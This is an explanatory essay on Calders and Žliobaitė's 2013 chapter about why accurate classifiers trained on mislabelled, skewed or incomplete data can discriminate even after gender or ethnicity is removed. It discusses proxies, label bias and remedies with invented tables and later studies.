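# Calders and Žliobaitė's "Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures" (2013)

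## The chapter and the view it disputes

"Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures" is a 2013 book chapter by the computer scientists Toon Calders and Indrė Žliobaitė. It is about classifiers, models that assign a case to a category, such as "grant the loan", from the attributes recorded for that case. Banks and insurers build classifiers by running a learning algorithm on their past cases. Calders and Žliobaitė argue that accurate learning can lead to discrimination if the past records are wrong, skewed or incomplete, and that deleting gender or ethnicity from the data does not reliably prevent this. They dispute the natural expectation that an algorithm designed only to predict correctly will be free of prejudice, especially once those attributes are deleted.

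### Publication and authors

The chapter appears on pages 43 to 57 of *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society*, which Springer released in August 2012 with a copyright date of 2013. Three of the book's four editors worked in law faculties, Bart Custers and Bart Schermer at Leiden and Tal Zarsky at Haifa. The fourth, Calders, taught computer science at Eindhoven.

Much of the book grew out of a project funded by the Dutch research council, NWO, under a programme on responsible innovation. The project team wanted to know how far one could build legal and ethical rules into data mining algorithms (programs that search large databases for patterns) to prevent discrimination. Custers (2013) writes in *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society*, the volume's introduction, that the project should have ended in October 2010, after a year. The team carried on, particularly after discovering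 that databases stripped of gender, ethnic background and nationality still yielded patterns that might discriminate. Custers writes that "things were far more complicated than everyone initially thought", so the chapter explains a result that had surprised the editors' own team. A panel of people from industry and government then asked for a book that readers without technical training could follow, which probably explains why the chapter uses small tables and no equations.

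Calders had already published several fixes for the problem the chapter describes. Kamiran and Calders (2009), in *Classifying without discriminating*, "massaged" biased training data by making the smallest changes that would remove the bias, then trained a classifier on the result. On credit approval data, this significantly reduced the prejudice in its predictions without losing too much accuracy. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, posed the general problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are statistically independent of a given binary attribute. Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, adapted a simple type of classifier to meet this requirement in three ways. One treats the unbiased outcome as a hidden variable and estimates it from the data. The paper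 later won a prize for lasting influence, as TU Delft reported in *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

Žliobaitė was a lecturer at Bournemouth and had earlier been a postdoctoral researcher at Eindhoven. She had also worked in credit analysis in banking for six years, and the chapter often uses loans as examples. On her research page, *Ethics, transparency and accountability of AI*, she dates the start of research on fairness in machine learning to around 2009, which puts the chapter among the field's early work.

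### How a classifier learns and what accuracy measures

One of the chapter's examples is a car insurer with a table of past clients, one per row. The columns record attributes such as gender, age, years of driving experience and type of car. Another column holds each client's label, which is the outcome the company wants to predict. Here the label is whether the client is high-risk, which the company determines from the client's claims. Gender is also a sensitive attribute, meaning that the law restricts treating people differently based on it.

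The learning algorithm looks for a model that relates the other columns to the label. The model may be a set of rules, such as Calders and Žliobaitė's example that if gender is male and car type is sport, then risk is high. A new client's label is not yet known, so the company uses the model to predict the risk from the client's attributes and advises its agent on the price.

Analysts usually test a classifier on labelled rows they set aside before training. Accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct. If the insurer holds back 1,000 clients and the classifier gets 870 of them correct, its accuracy is 87 per cent. The 130 mistakes count equally, whoever they affect, and "correct" only means that the prediction matches the recorded label.

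Calders and Žliobaitė stipulate that the learning process in all their scenarios aims only for the highest possible accuracy. Nobody involved wants to discriminate. This makes their task harder, because it rules out the easy explanation that a prejudiced person tampered with the model.

### The case for leaving the sensitive attribute out

Fairness through unawareness is the policy of withholding the sensitive attribute from the model and treating the result as fair. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) describes the basic idea that a decision-maker without access to a person's gender, skin colour or ethnic origin seemingly cannot discriminate on those grounds. A formula that omits gender avoids the risk that a human loan officer told to ignore gender will still be swayed by it.

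A fixed classifier also offers something close to a formal guarantee. It is a function of its inputs, so two applicants with identical entries must receive identical decisions. If the only inputs are income, occupation and credit history, a man and a woman who match on all three will always get the same decision, and an auditor can check this by reading the list of inputs. Few rules for human decision-makers are as easy to verify.

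The aim of prediction also seems neutral. Whether a borrower will repay is a factual question, so a model that helps a bank answer it accurately seems to favour nobody. Calders and Žliobaitė acknowledge that people often regard data mining as "purely rational and without prejudice" because it rests on statistics. Public officials have reasoned similarly. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) describe an Austrian algorithm for allocating job training to unemployed people. Officials dismissed concerns about discrimination by arguing that the predictions reflected people's actual chances in the labour market. That algorithm used gender as an input. The same defence would seem even stronger for a model that had no information about gender.

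The last consideration is privacy. If the model doesn't use ethnicity, the company need not ask about it, store it or risk leaking it. Custers reports the argument that without sensitive data nobody can find sensitive patterns, and cites the European Data Protection Directive of 1995, Article 8 of which limited the processing of data on ethnic origin, religious belief, health and similar matters. On this view, removing ethnicity from the data serves both data protection and equal treatment.

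Some recent evidence also supports the policy. Höltgen and Oliver note that many classifiers estimate a probability and then give the favourable decision to everyone at or above a threshold, commonly one half. Suppose that 52 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women succeed at something, and that gender is the only input. A model that estimates both figures correctly puts every man above the threshold and every woman below it. The demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share given the favourable decision, is then 100 percentage points, although the success rates in the data differ by only four.

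Real models have more inputs and give less stark results, but Höltgen and Oliver prove a general version. They assume that the model's probabilities are correct on average within each group at every level of prediction. They also assume that the disadvantaged group is more common than the other at every prediction below the threshold and less common at every prediction above it. Under these assumptions, the demographic parity gap is at least as large as the difference in outcomes in the data. In experiments on several datasets, they found that models without the sensitive attribute could be fairer by this measure with almost the same accuracy. They do not offer unawareness as a simple solution, but they ask anyone who feeds gender into a predictive model to give a clear and well-founded justification.

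Leaving an attribute out may well reduce a disparity, which counts in the policy's favour. The chapter does not contradict this, but Calders and Žliobaitė dispute the stronger claim that leaving the attribute out is enough to make the decisions fair.

The stronger claim persists. Hinsch describes fairness through unawareness as the "still dominant" paradigm and finds it in both commercial practice and law. Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, excludes gender from its scoring. Anti-discrimination law typically lists protected attributes. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, lists race, colour, sex, language, religion and others. Hinsch credits the approach with a significant part in the fight against discrimination since the 1960s, but rejects it as a theory because a list of suspect attributes is not enough to determine which differences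 in treatment are acceptable.

### Two assumptions behind the method

A model that scores well on the rows the insurer held back should also predict well for future clients, but only under certain conditions. Calders and Žliobaitė identify two assumptions that computational models typically rely on.

One assumption is that the population will stay the same between the collection of the data and the use of the model. Workers in the car industry may repay loans differently in a boom and in a crisis, so a model trained on data from a boom may predict their repayment wrongly in a crisis. Populations also differ by place, so a model that a bank trains on customers in Brazil may not be correct for customers in Germany.

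The other assumption is that the training data represent the population well. The data should have the same share of good and bad clients as the market, the same spread of ages and the same proportions of men and women. Calders and Žliobaitė distinguish two ways in which this assumption can fail. A bank may select the wrong people, for instance by using data only from residents of a large city and then applying its model to rural customers with other jobs and spending habits. It may also collect too few facts about the people it selects. If it never asks how stable a person's income is, the model must treat steady and erratic earners alike, although income stability is one of the main factors in whether people repay.

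The chapter groups both assumptions under the statistical term "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed, which strictly means that every case is drawn separately from the same distribution. The term fits the problems of changing populations and skewed samples, but it fits missing facts less well, since a perfect random sample can still lack a column for income stability. The choice of term makes little difference to the argument, but the distinction matters when looking for a remedy, because adding more rows of the same kind will not supply a missing column.

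Calders and Žliobaitė think it reasonable to expect a model to apply the knowledge in old records to new decisions if the assumptions hold. They trace discrimination to incorrect labels, biased sampling and incomplete data, which violate those assumptions. The usual accuracy test gives little protection against these faults because the test rows come from the same table as the training rows and so tend to share them.

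### What the authors count as discrimination

Showing that a classifier discriminates requires a definition that does not mention motives. Calders and Žliobaitė propose that a classifier discriminates with respect to a sensitive attribute if it predicts different labels for two people who differ only in that attribute, and perhaps in characteristics irrelevant to the task.

The clause about irrelevant characteristics looks like a minor qualification, yet the whole dispute with unawareness turns on it. Without it, any classifier that lacks the sensitive attribute is innocent by construction, since two people who differ in nothing else have identical inputs. The chapter's example is a woman who is "wearing a skirt". Imagine a lender that deletes gender and keeps a column for skirts. It turns her down and accepts a man with the same income and credit history, then explains that gender had nothing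 to do with it and that the skirt decided the matter. Calders and Žliobaitė close off this escape. Skirts have no bearing on credit and correlate highly with gender, so the two applicants still count as alike, and the different decisions count as discrimination. (In their concluding section they fall back on a looser wording, in which the two candidates are "otherwise" identical. Read literally, that version would acquit the lender.)

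Wearing a skirt is clearly irrelevant to a loan application. An address in a mortgage application is harder to classify, because it helps determine the property's value and can also reveal the applicant's ethnicity. Calders and Žliobaitė acknowledge that separating relevant from irrelevant attributes is often far from obvious, and their definition includes no procedure for doing it. The definition is also hard to apply because real records contain so many attributes that few people in them have an "identical twin" of the other gender or another ethnicity. They list measuring discrimination in such data as one of two urgent open problems.

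Calders and Žliobaitė cite the European Union's 2000 directive on racial and ethnic equality as legal support. Under its Article 2, indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means are appropriate and necessary. The skirt column is a neutral criterion of this kind, applied to gender instead of race or ethnicity. Calders and Žliobaitė consider their definition consistent with the law on both direct and indirect discrimination.

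The chapter's definition matches the directive's test only loosely. The directive's test concerns the disadvantage of a group and then lets the decision-maker offer a justification, whereas the chapter compares two individuals and addresses justification only through the word "relevant". Calders's earlier papers used another standard, independence between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, which amounts to a demographic parity gap of zero. These standards can give different results. If one group has lower incomes, a lender that treats applicants with equal incomes equally may satisfy the chapter's definition and still accept fewer people from that group. Under European law, the question would then be whether the income criterion was justified.

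Calders and Žliobaitė also stress that all their examples are "purely fictitious" and reflect neither their experience nor their beliefs about where discrimination happens. They describe the chapter as a "purely mechanical study" of how they believe such processes occur. Its three data tables, on car insurance, lending and university admissions, contain eight imaginary people each. One coherent counterexample, even an invented one, is enough to refute the claim that an accurate and unaware classifier cannot discriminate. But the examples don't show how often real banks and insurers end up in such a situation, or how large the effect is when they do.

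## How accurate learning from faulty data can discriminate

Calders and Žliobaitė build their argument on three invented scenarios, which involve wrong labels, biased sampling and missing attributes. Wrong labels violate the assumption that the population will stay the same, and the other two flaws violate the assumption that the training data represent the population.

### Wrong labels

An employment bureau wants software that suggests suitable jobs to unemployed people. It trains a model on the records of former applicants who found work, linking their education and interests to the jobs they got. Suppose that employers used to deny women senior board posts. The model will learn the link between gender and these posts and suggest them to men but not to equally qualified women.

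Aiming for accuracy doesn't prevent this, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the bureau also keeps records of failed applications, and that 100 men and 100 women applied for board posts, all of them well qualified. Employers appointed 70 of the men and 10 of the women. A model that predicts success for every man and failure for every woman matches 160 of the 200 records, an accuracy of 80 per cent. A model that predicts success for everyone matches only 80, or 40 per cent, so anyone who chooses between them by accuracy, as is usual, will choose the one that discriminates. If the label were instead whether the applicant was qualified, the model that predicts success for everyone would be right every time, and the other would be right only about the men.

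The records accurately show what employers decided, but the bureau wants to know who would suit the job. Researchers now call this problem label bias. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines it formally. If Y* is the label one wants to predict and Ỹ is the recorded label, there is label bias when the probability that Ỹ = Y* is different for one group than for everyone else. In the invented example, that probability is 70 per cent for men and 10 per cent for women, but the bureau cannot calculate it because its table does not include Y*. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because it depends on what the model is supposed to predict.

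In the chapter's other example of wrong labels, the people who recorded them made no unfair decision. A bank wants to make special offers to its wealthier customers but can't see the accounts and shares they hold elsewhere, so it trains a model to predict from demographic data which customers are likely to have a high income. Men earn more than women in the old records, so the model excludes women from the offer. The pay gap has since narrowed. Calders and Žliobaitė cite figures that put women's earnings at 59 cents for every dollar men earned in 1979 and 81 cents in 2009. The labels were right when the bank recorded them, but gender now predicts income less accurately than it did.

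An analyst who knows this can use a technique that learns only the part of the relation between demographics and income that is independent of gender. Calders and Žliobaitė say this makes the model both less discriminatory and more accurate.

The remark needs some qualification, because the gain in accuracy is for new customers, and a test on old rows would probably show a loss. The gain also depends on how far the gap has closed. The gap was 41 cents in 1979 and 19 cents in 2009, so in 2009 a model that still assumed the 1979 gap would be off by 22 cents, and a model that assumed no gap would be off by 19. On this rough measure, ignoring gender is only slightly more accurate. If the gap had narrowed only to 30 cents, ignoring gender would have made the predictions worse.

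### Biased sampling

In the second scenario, every label is correct, but the sample does not represent all drivers. Police increase alcohol checks in an area to reduce accidents. They concentrate on young drivers, who cause more accidents, and stop drivers over 40 only when they strongly suspect drunkenness. Analysts then use the test results to train a model that predicts who is likely to drive drunk from age, gender, ethnicity, social class and type of car. The model may rate women over 40 as especially likely to drive drunk.

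Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 women over 40 drive in the area and 100 of them are drunk. Police test 50 women whose driving looks suspicious and find 25 drunk, so the rate in the data is 50 per cent, while the true rate is 1 per cent. Police also test 2,000 young men at random and find 60 drunk, which is 3 per cent and close to the true rate. A model trained on these results would rate the women as far more dangerous, although the young men are about three times as likely to be drunk.

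This is selection bias, which means that the cases in the data do not represent the population to which the model will be applied. The estimate for women is too high because the officers chose women who already showed signs of being drunk, and the table doesn't record those signs. The small number of women tested is a lesser problem. If police had picked 50 women at random, they would most likely have found no drunk drivers. The estimate would have been rough, as estimates from few cases are, but not systematically too high.

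Calders and Žliobaitė admit that the mistake is obvious in this example, but they consider sample bias very common and hard to solve. They mention medical studies that include only people with certain symptoms, and telephone surveys that use a purchased list of numbers. Airport staff who search some ethnic groups more often than others will also produce a skewed database, even if the searches find nothing. In mortgage lending, the skew can begin before anyone applies if a lender advertises only in selected neighbourhoods or gives some people better advice than others.

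How people use the model partly determines whether such an error lasts. If police stopped women over 40 at random, about 99 in every 100 tests would be negative, and they would soon discover the mistake. A bank that wrongly rejects a group of applicants can't discover its mistake this way, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

### Missing attributes

The third scenario returns to the car insurer. How someone drives has a large effect on their risk of accidents, but the insurer doesn't know it. Finding out would mean questioning relatives, following the customer's car or collecting records of fines, all of which would take a great deal of time and invade the customer's privacy. The model has to use the columns it has. Calders and Žliobaitė illustrate this with eight imaginary customers:

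| Customer | Gender | Age | Horsepower | Driving style (unknown to insurer) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | 30 | High | Aggressive | High |
| 2 | Male | 35 | Low | Aggressive | Low |
| 3 | Female | 24 | Medium | Calm | Low |
| 4 | Female | 18 | Medium | Aggressive | High |
| 5 | Male | 65 | High | Calm | Low |
| 6 | Male | 54 | Low | Aggressive | High |
| 7 | Female | 21 | Low | Calm | Low |
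| 8 | Female | 29 | Medium | Calm | Low |

According to the chapter, driving style is the decisive factor in risk, and age and gender are highly correlated with risk because they are connected to driving style. The insurer can't observe driving style, so gender acts as a proxy for it, and the insurer will charge young men more.

The table supports only part of this. Driving style predicts risk well, since calling aggressive drivers high-risk and calm drivers low-risk is right for seven of the eight customers. Gender also matches driving style fairly well: three of the four men drive aggressively, and three of the four women drive calmly. But calling men high-risk and women low-risk is right for only five customers, no more than calling everyone low-risk. Age does no better, as the high-risk customers are 34 years old on average and the low-risk customers about 35. An algorithm designed for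 accuracy would therefore gain little from using either attribute.

In a larger invented example, gender is linked to risk through aggressive driving. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women drive aggressively, and that 75 per cent of aggressive drivers are high-risk, while no calm drivers are. Then 45 of the men and 15 of the women are high-risk. An insurer that knows only gender, and sets premiums in proportion to this risk, will charge men three times as much as women. It will charge each of the 40 calm men for a 45 per cent risk, though his own is zero, and each of the 20 aggressive women for a 15 per cent risk, though hers is 75 per cent. The chapter likewise describes a calm man paying more than an aggressive woman of the same age with the same car.

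This example works for premiums, which can rise or fall with a probability. A classifier that can only output "high-risk" or "low-risk" would label both groups low-risk, because fewer than half of either group are high-risk. But if, say, 80 of the men drove aggressively, 60 per cent of men would be high-risk, and the most accurate model based on gender alone would discriminate by labelling every man high-risk.

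The insurer's labels are correct, its sample is representative and men really are riskier on average. Economists call this statistical discrimination, in which rational, unprejudiced people treat members of a group differently because they judge individuals by the group's average. Calders and Žliobaitė accept that this may be rational, but note that the law may still count it as discrimination, since the calm man pays for a group characteristic he doesn't share. An exemption in EU law had let member states permit different premiums for men and women where accurate statistics supported them. According to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's case summary, *CJEU - C 236/09*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exemption in its *Test-Achats* ruling of March 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012.

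A model with incomplete data has to generalise from something, and may also give too much weight to the car's colour or the city where its owner lives. Calders and Žliobaitė's key point is that the law considers it inappropriate to generalise from some attributes, such as gender and religion, but acceptable to generalise from others, such as horsepower. This makes the third scenario harder to dismiss as bad data work than the other two. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) makes a similar argument about lending, concluding that uncertainty alone can make it harder to identify equally qualified applicants from different groups, and so lead to unequal outcomes.

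Insurers can now collect some of the missing information with GPS devices, so the scenario can be tested on real drivers. Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín (2016), in *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, studied 8,198 drivers under 30 with GPS-based policies from a large Spanish insurer. The men drove 34 kilometres a day on average and the women 28. They also drove more at night and covered more of their distance above the speed limit. Ayuso and colleagues modelled how long it took each driver to have a first at-fault accident. Men had theirs sooner, even after the model accounted for speeding, night driving and city driving. When the researchers added the distance driven per day, gender no longer had a significant effect.

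The result supports the mechanism, but not quite the chapter's guess about what was hidden. Gender seems to have been largely a proxy for how much people drove, and speeding and night driving, which are closer to driving style, were not enough to explain the difference. The drivers were all young and had chosen to be tracked, so the finding may not hold for everyone. But Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens (2018), in *Unraveling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing*, also found that driving data made gender redundant for setting prices. Recording where and when customers drive lets the insurer stop judging men by their average, which solves the practical problem that Calders and Žliobaitė described, but it reduces customers' privacy.

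### Can biased decisions corrupt an objective label?

The drink-driving and job-matching examples use different kinds of label. Calders and Žliobaitė call a label objective if assigning it involves no human interpretation, so that observers can't disagree about it. Their examples are whether a customer repaid a loan, whether a suspect carried a concealed weapon and whether a driver failed an alcohol test. Subjective labels involve judgement, as when a manager assesses a job candidate or a university decides whom to admit. Calders and Žliobaitė claim that biased past decisions can make subjective labels incorrect, but not objective ones. Police may choose unfairly whom to search, for example, but that doesn't change whether the people they search are carrying weapons.

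A study of American health care challenges this claim. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to find patients who need extra care. The patients it selects may get dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, which came from insurance claims and so was about as objective as a label can be.

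Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

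This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients, by $1,801 a year among those with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper suggests possible reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors perceive and treat Black patients. In the paper's words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". When the researchers simulated a selection process that closed the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

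So an objective label did carry the effects of unequal treatment, some of which may have resulted from biased decisions by doctors. Calders and Žliobaitė could fairly reply that the costs were correct as costs, and that the mistake was to predict them when the aim was to find sick people. Their first scenario already covers cases in which the recorded labels differ from the ones we want to predict. Mullainathan and Obermeyer described the problem in much the same way in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021). The remedy is also consistent with this diagnosis. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to replace cost with an index that combined health and cost, one measure of the bias fell by 84 per cent, although they changed nothing else and the model still did not use race.

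The reply keeps the first scenario valid, but it makes the distinction between objective and subjective labels less useful as a safeguard. An analyst who relied on that distinction would have approved the cost label. The same problem arises in criminal justice, where a computer can record rearrests without making any judgement. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) treats rearrest as a flawed substitute for reoffending, which is what courts want to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) attributes the difference between rearrest and reoffending to reporting practices and overpolicing, and notes that true criminal behaviour is fundamentally unobservable. A hospital, by contrast, could assess its patients' health needs in more detail.

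Some objective labels are wrong even though they are meant to measure the right thing. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen level in the blood. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* reports that all five oximeter models it covers gave higher readings for patients with darker skin. At the same true oxygen level, the average difference between a median dark and a median light skin tone was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, enough to make the devices miss substantially more cases of dangerously low oxygen. A model trained on these readings would inherit the error. The error can arise without any biased decision about a patient, so the chapter's claim holds if read literally. But the chapter also says that objective labels will be correct even if the data collection is biased, which is too optimistic.

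Loan repayment, the chapter's example of an objective label, raises a harder problem. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that employers who discriminate may be less likely to hire a person with a disability, who may then struggle to repay a loan. The bank has recorded the outcome correctly, and repayment is what it wants to predict. Whether the label is biased depends on whether the bank should predict repayment as things are or as they would be if employers were fair. Choosing a different label won't settle this, because nobody has data on how people would repay if employers were fair. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) makes the same point about medicine, where doctors may want to know how ill a patient would have been in different circumstances but can only record how ill the patient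 was.

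## Whether removing the sensitive attribute is enough

The model could use gender in all of the chapter's scenarios. Calders and Žliobaitė argue that the simple remedy of deleting that column fails when other attributes carry the same information. They show this with an invented table of loan decisions, then use a table of university admissions to reject another simple remedy, training a separate model for each group.

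### The lending table

The bank's label is its own past decision, so the table does not show who repaid:

| Customer | Ethnicity | Work experience | Postal code | Loan decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | European | 12 years | 1212 | Approved |
| 2 | Asian | 2 years | 1010 | Refused |
| 3 | European | 5 years | 1221 | Approved |
| 4 | Asian | 10 years | 1011 | Refused |
| 5 | European | 10 years | 1200 | Approved |
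| 6 | Asian | 5 years | 1001 | Refused |
| 7 | European | 12 years | 1212 | Approved |
| 8 | Asian | 2 years | 1010 | Refused |

If the bank deletes ethnicity from its records, the algorithm may learn to approve customers whose postal code starts with 12 and refuse everyone else. This rule reproduces all eight past decisions, accepting all four Europeans and none of the four Asians, so the demographic parity gap remains 100 percentage points. The postal code is a perfect proxy for ethnicity in this example. Real postal codes are weaker proxies, but Calders and Žliobaitė note that they can still correlate highly with ethnicity, since people may choose to live near relatives or their own community.

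Work experience predicts the bank's decisions less accurately than the postal code does. Customers 4 and 5 both have ten years of experience, and customers 3 and 6 both have five, but the bank approved only one customer in each pair. A rule based on experience alone must get one decision in each pair wrong, so it can reproduce at most six decisions. An algorithm designed for accuracy will therefore use the postal code instead.

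The bank could delete the postal code too. With a cut-off at ten years of experience, the model accepts three Europeans and one Asian, and the gap falls from 100 points to 50. Cut-offs at five or twelve years are equally accurate and leave the same gap. The gap remains because the Europeans in the table average almost ten years of experience and the Asians fewer than five. The chapter's definition permits this gap if experience is relevant to the loan, but the independence standard in Calders's earlier papers does not.

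Calders and Žliobaitė have a different objection to also removing a proxy such as the postal code. In a mortgage application, the postal code may carry legitimate information about house prices, which the bank would lose.

This objection weakens Calders and Žliobaitė's own verdict on the table. They describe customers 4 and 5 as identical except for ethnicity, and call the different decisions discriminatory. But customer 4 lives in postal code 1011 and customer 5 in 1200, so the two are alike only if postal code is irrelevant to the loan. If houses in 1200 hold their value better, the bank has at least the beginning of a defence. The table shows that a model can reproduce the old pattern exactly without the ethnicity column. Whether that pattern is discriminatory depends on a judgement about postal codes that no algorithm can make from these eight rows.

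### Proxies made of several attributes

A bank that looks for suspicious columns one at a time may also miss proxies that reveal gender only in combination with other facts. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define an attribute as a proxy for gender if some set of other facts does not determine a person's gender by itself but does once the attribute is known.

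Sonna and Grastien give an example from a well-known set of German credit records, in which no single woman had applied for a loan to buy a car. Neither the purpose of a loan nor marital status reveals gender on its own, but an applicant in these records who is single and wants a car must be a man. They imagine an applicant called Yahya, whose approval by the model is explained by his age, savings, marital status, the length of his last loan and the purpose of the new one. Gender isn't part of the explanation, but the explanation can apply only to men.

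They also prove that whenever such a proxy exists, two decision procedures can treat every real person identically even though only one of them uses gender. This weakens one of the main attractions of fairness through unawareness, which is that an auditor can check it by reading the list of inputs. However, the definition requires the attributes to determine gender with certainty, and most real proxies only make one gender more likely.

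### When deletion works

The chapter's admissions table has a test score and a level for each applicant:

| Applicant | Gender | Test score | Level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male | 82 | A | Accepted |
| 2 | Female | 85 | A | Accepted |
| 3 | Male | 75 | B | Accepted |
| 4 | Female | 75 | B | Rejected |
| 5 | Male | 65 | A | Rejected |
| 6 | Female | 62 | A | Rejected |
| 7 | Male | 91 | B | Accepted |
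| 8 | Female | 81 | B | Accepted |

Suppose the university trains one model on the men and another on the women. Neither model takes gender as an input, so each may seem objective. But the men's model learns to accept everyone who scores over 70, and the women's model everyone who scores at least 80. Applicants 3 and 4 have the same score and level, but only the man gets in. Gender still affects the decision because it determines which model the university applies.

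Calders and Žliobaitė take the example no further, but deleting gender works for the applicants in this table. A single model without gender has to treat applicants 3 and 4 alike, because nothing else distinguishes them. A cut-off of 70 accepts both and a cut-off of 80 rejects both. Either way, the model matches seven of the eight past decisions and accepts equal numbers of men and women, whereas the university had accepted three men and two women. The two cut-offs are equally accurate, but the choice between them determines whether the woman the university rejected is admitted or the man it accepted is rejected too.

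Deletion works here because the other columns reveal almost nothing about gender. Each level has two men and two women, and the men's and women's scores overlap. In the lending table, deletion fails because the postal code remains. When Calders and Žliobaitė introduce the remedy, they say that it does not help if other attributes correlate with the sensitive one, but in the conclusion they say only that deletion is not sufficient.

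How much this condition helps in practice depends on the data. Hinsch considers deleting the sensitive attribute futile because any dataset that contains most of the relevant information will almost inevitably include proxies for every protected attribute. He adds that deletion can harm the people it is meant to protect. For example, women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average, but pay the same for insurance if the insurer ignores gender.

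### Two kinds of remedy and two open problems

Calders and Žliobaitė recommend either correcting the training data or constraining the training. To correct the data, an analyst can change labels, duplicate or delete rows, add synthetic rows, or transform the attributes into a new representation. In the admissions table, changing applicant 4's label to accepted is enough. A single cut-off of 70 then fits all eight rows, and using gender no longer improves the fit.

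The other approach leaves the data alone and has the algorithm search for the most accurate model that also meets a limit on discrimination. The method depends on the type of model, but the lending table shows how such a limit lowers accuracy. Each departure from the bank's past decisions narrows the gap by at most 25 points, so reducing it to 50 points takes at least two departures. Closing it takes four, which leaves the model matching only half of the records. The lower accuracy is a real loss only if the bank's decisions were right.

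Both approaches need a measure of discrimination. Measuring it is the first of the chapter's two open problems, because few people have a match who differs only in the sensitive attribute. Twenty yes-or-no attributes allow more than a million combinations. Even in the lending table, no European has an Asian "identical twin" unless one ignores the postal code. Calders and Žliobaitė ask for ways to judge whether two people are similar enough to compare, and want these to make sense in both law and data mining.

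The second open problem is to determine which information in an attribute is sensitive and which is legitimate. For instance, a bank might replace the postal code with the average house price in the area. This would discard some information about ethnicity, but prices may still differ between neighbourhoods with different ethnic compositions. The bank would then have to decide how much of the remaining difference it could justify.

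### Using sensitive data to correct a model

To relabel rows or limit a gap between groups, an analyst has to know who belongs to which group. Žliobaitė later argued for this with Custers in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination* (2016), which recommends using the sensitive attribute to build the model, but not as an input when the model makes decisions.

Their argument uses a standard result about regression, the method of fitting a line to data. Suppose that a salary *y* depends on education *x*, which is legitimate, and on ethnicity *s*, which is not:

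*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *βs* + *e*

Here *b*₁ is the true reward for a year of education, *β* is the effect of ethnicity and *e* is random noise. If the analyst leaves out *s*, the estimated reward for a year of education becomes

*b*₁ + *β* × Cov(*x*, *s*) / Var(*x*)

where Cov(*x*, *s*) measures how far education and ethnicity vary together, and Var(*x*) measures how widely education varies. The extra term disappears only if education and ethnicity are uncorrelated or ethnicity has no effect on salary.

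In an invented example, an employer pays €1,000 for each year of education and an extra €4,000 to members of the ethnic majority. Half the staff belong to the majority (*s* = 1 for them and 0 for the rest), and they have two more years of education on average. The covariance is then 0.5. If the variance of education is 4, the extra term is 4,000 × 0.5 / 4, or €500. In a model without ethnicity, the coefficient for education will therefore be €1,500 per year. The model will predict an average pay gap of €3,000 between the groups, although education accounts for only €2,000. The other €1,000 is a quarter of the majority's bonus, now part of the coefficient for education.

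If the analyst includes ethnicity, the model can estimate the two effects separately and put the effect of a year of education at €1,000. The employer can then use the same value of *s* for everyone when setting salaries, so that ethnicity doesn't affect the result. This works if *β* measures only discrimination. If ethnicity is also a proxy for a legitimate factor missing from the data, the correction will remove that factor's effect too.

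In the example, deleting the sensitive attribute alone removes three quarters of the bonus. According to the University of Helsinki's *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data*, Žliobaitė said in an interview with her university that removing a sensitive characteristic would be beneficial only if no other characteristics could correlate with it. The formula supports a weaker claim, that correlation can make the benefit incomplete.

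In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticise models that use the sensitive attribute in training but not in making decisions. They count both of the chapter's approaches among these and cite two of Calders's papers as examples. They argue that such a model can indirectly treat groups differently if the remaining attributes reveal group membership. For example, if a bank trained its model to accept equal shares of Europeans and Asians, the model could require less experience from customers whose postal code starts with 10. Lipton and colleagues think this deserves at least as much legal suspicion as a model that uses ethnicity openly.

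When the other attributes only partly reveal group membership, the model can also discriminate within a group. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had hired people purely on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five. An ordinary model selected women at 26 per cent of the rate for men. They then trained a model to equalise the rates without using gender as an input, and it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with less. Accuracy fell from 96 to 74 per cent.

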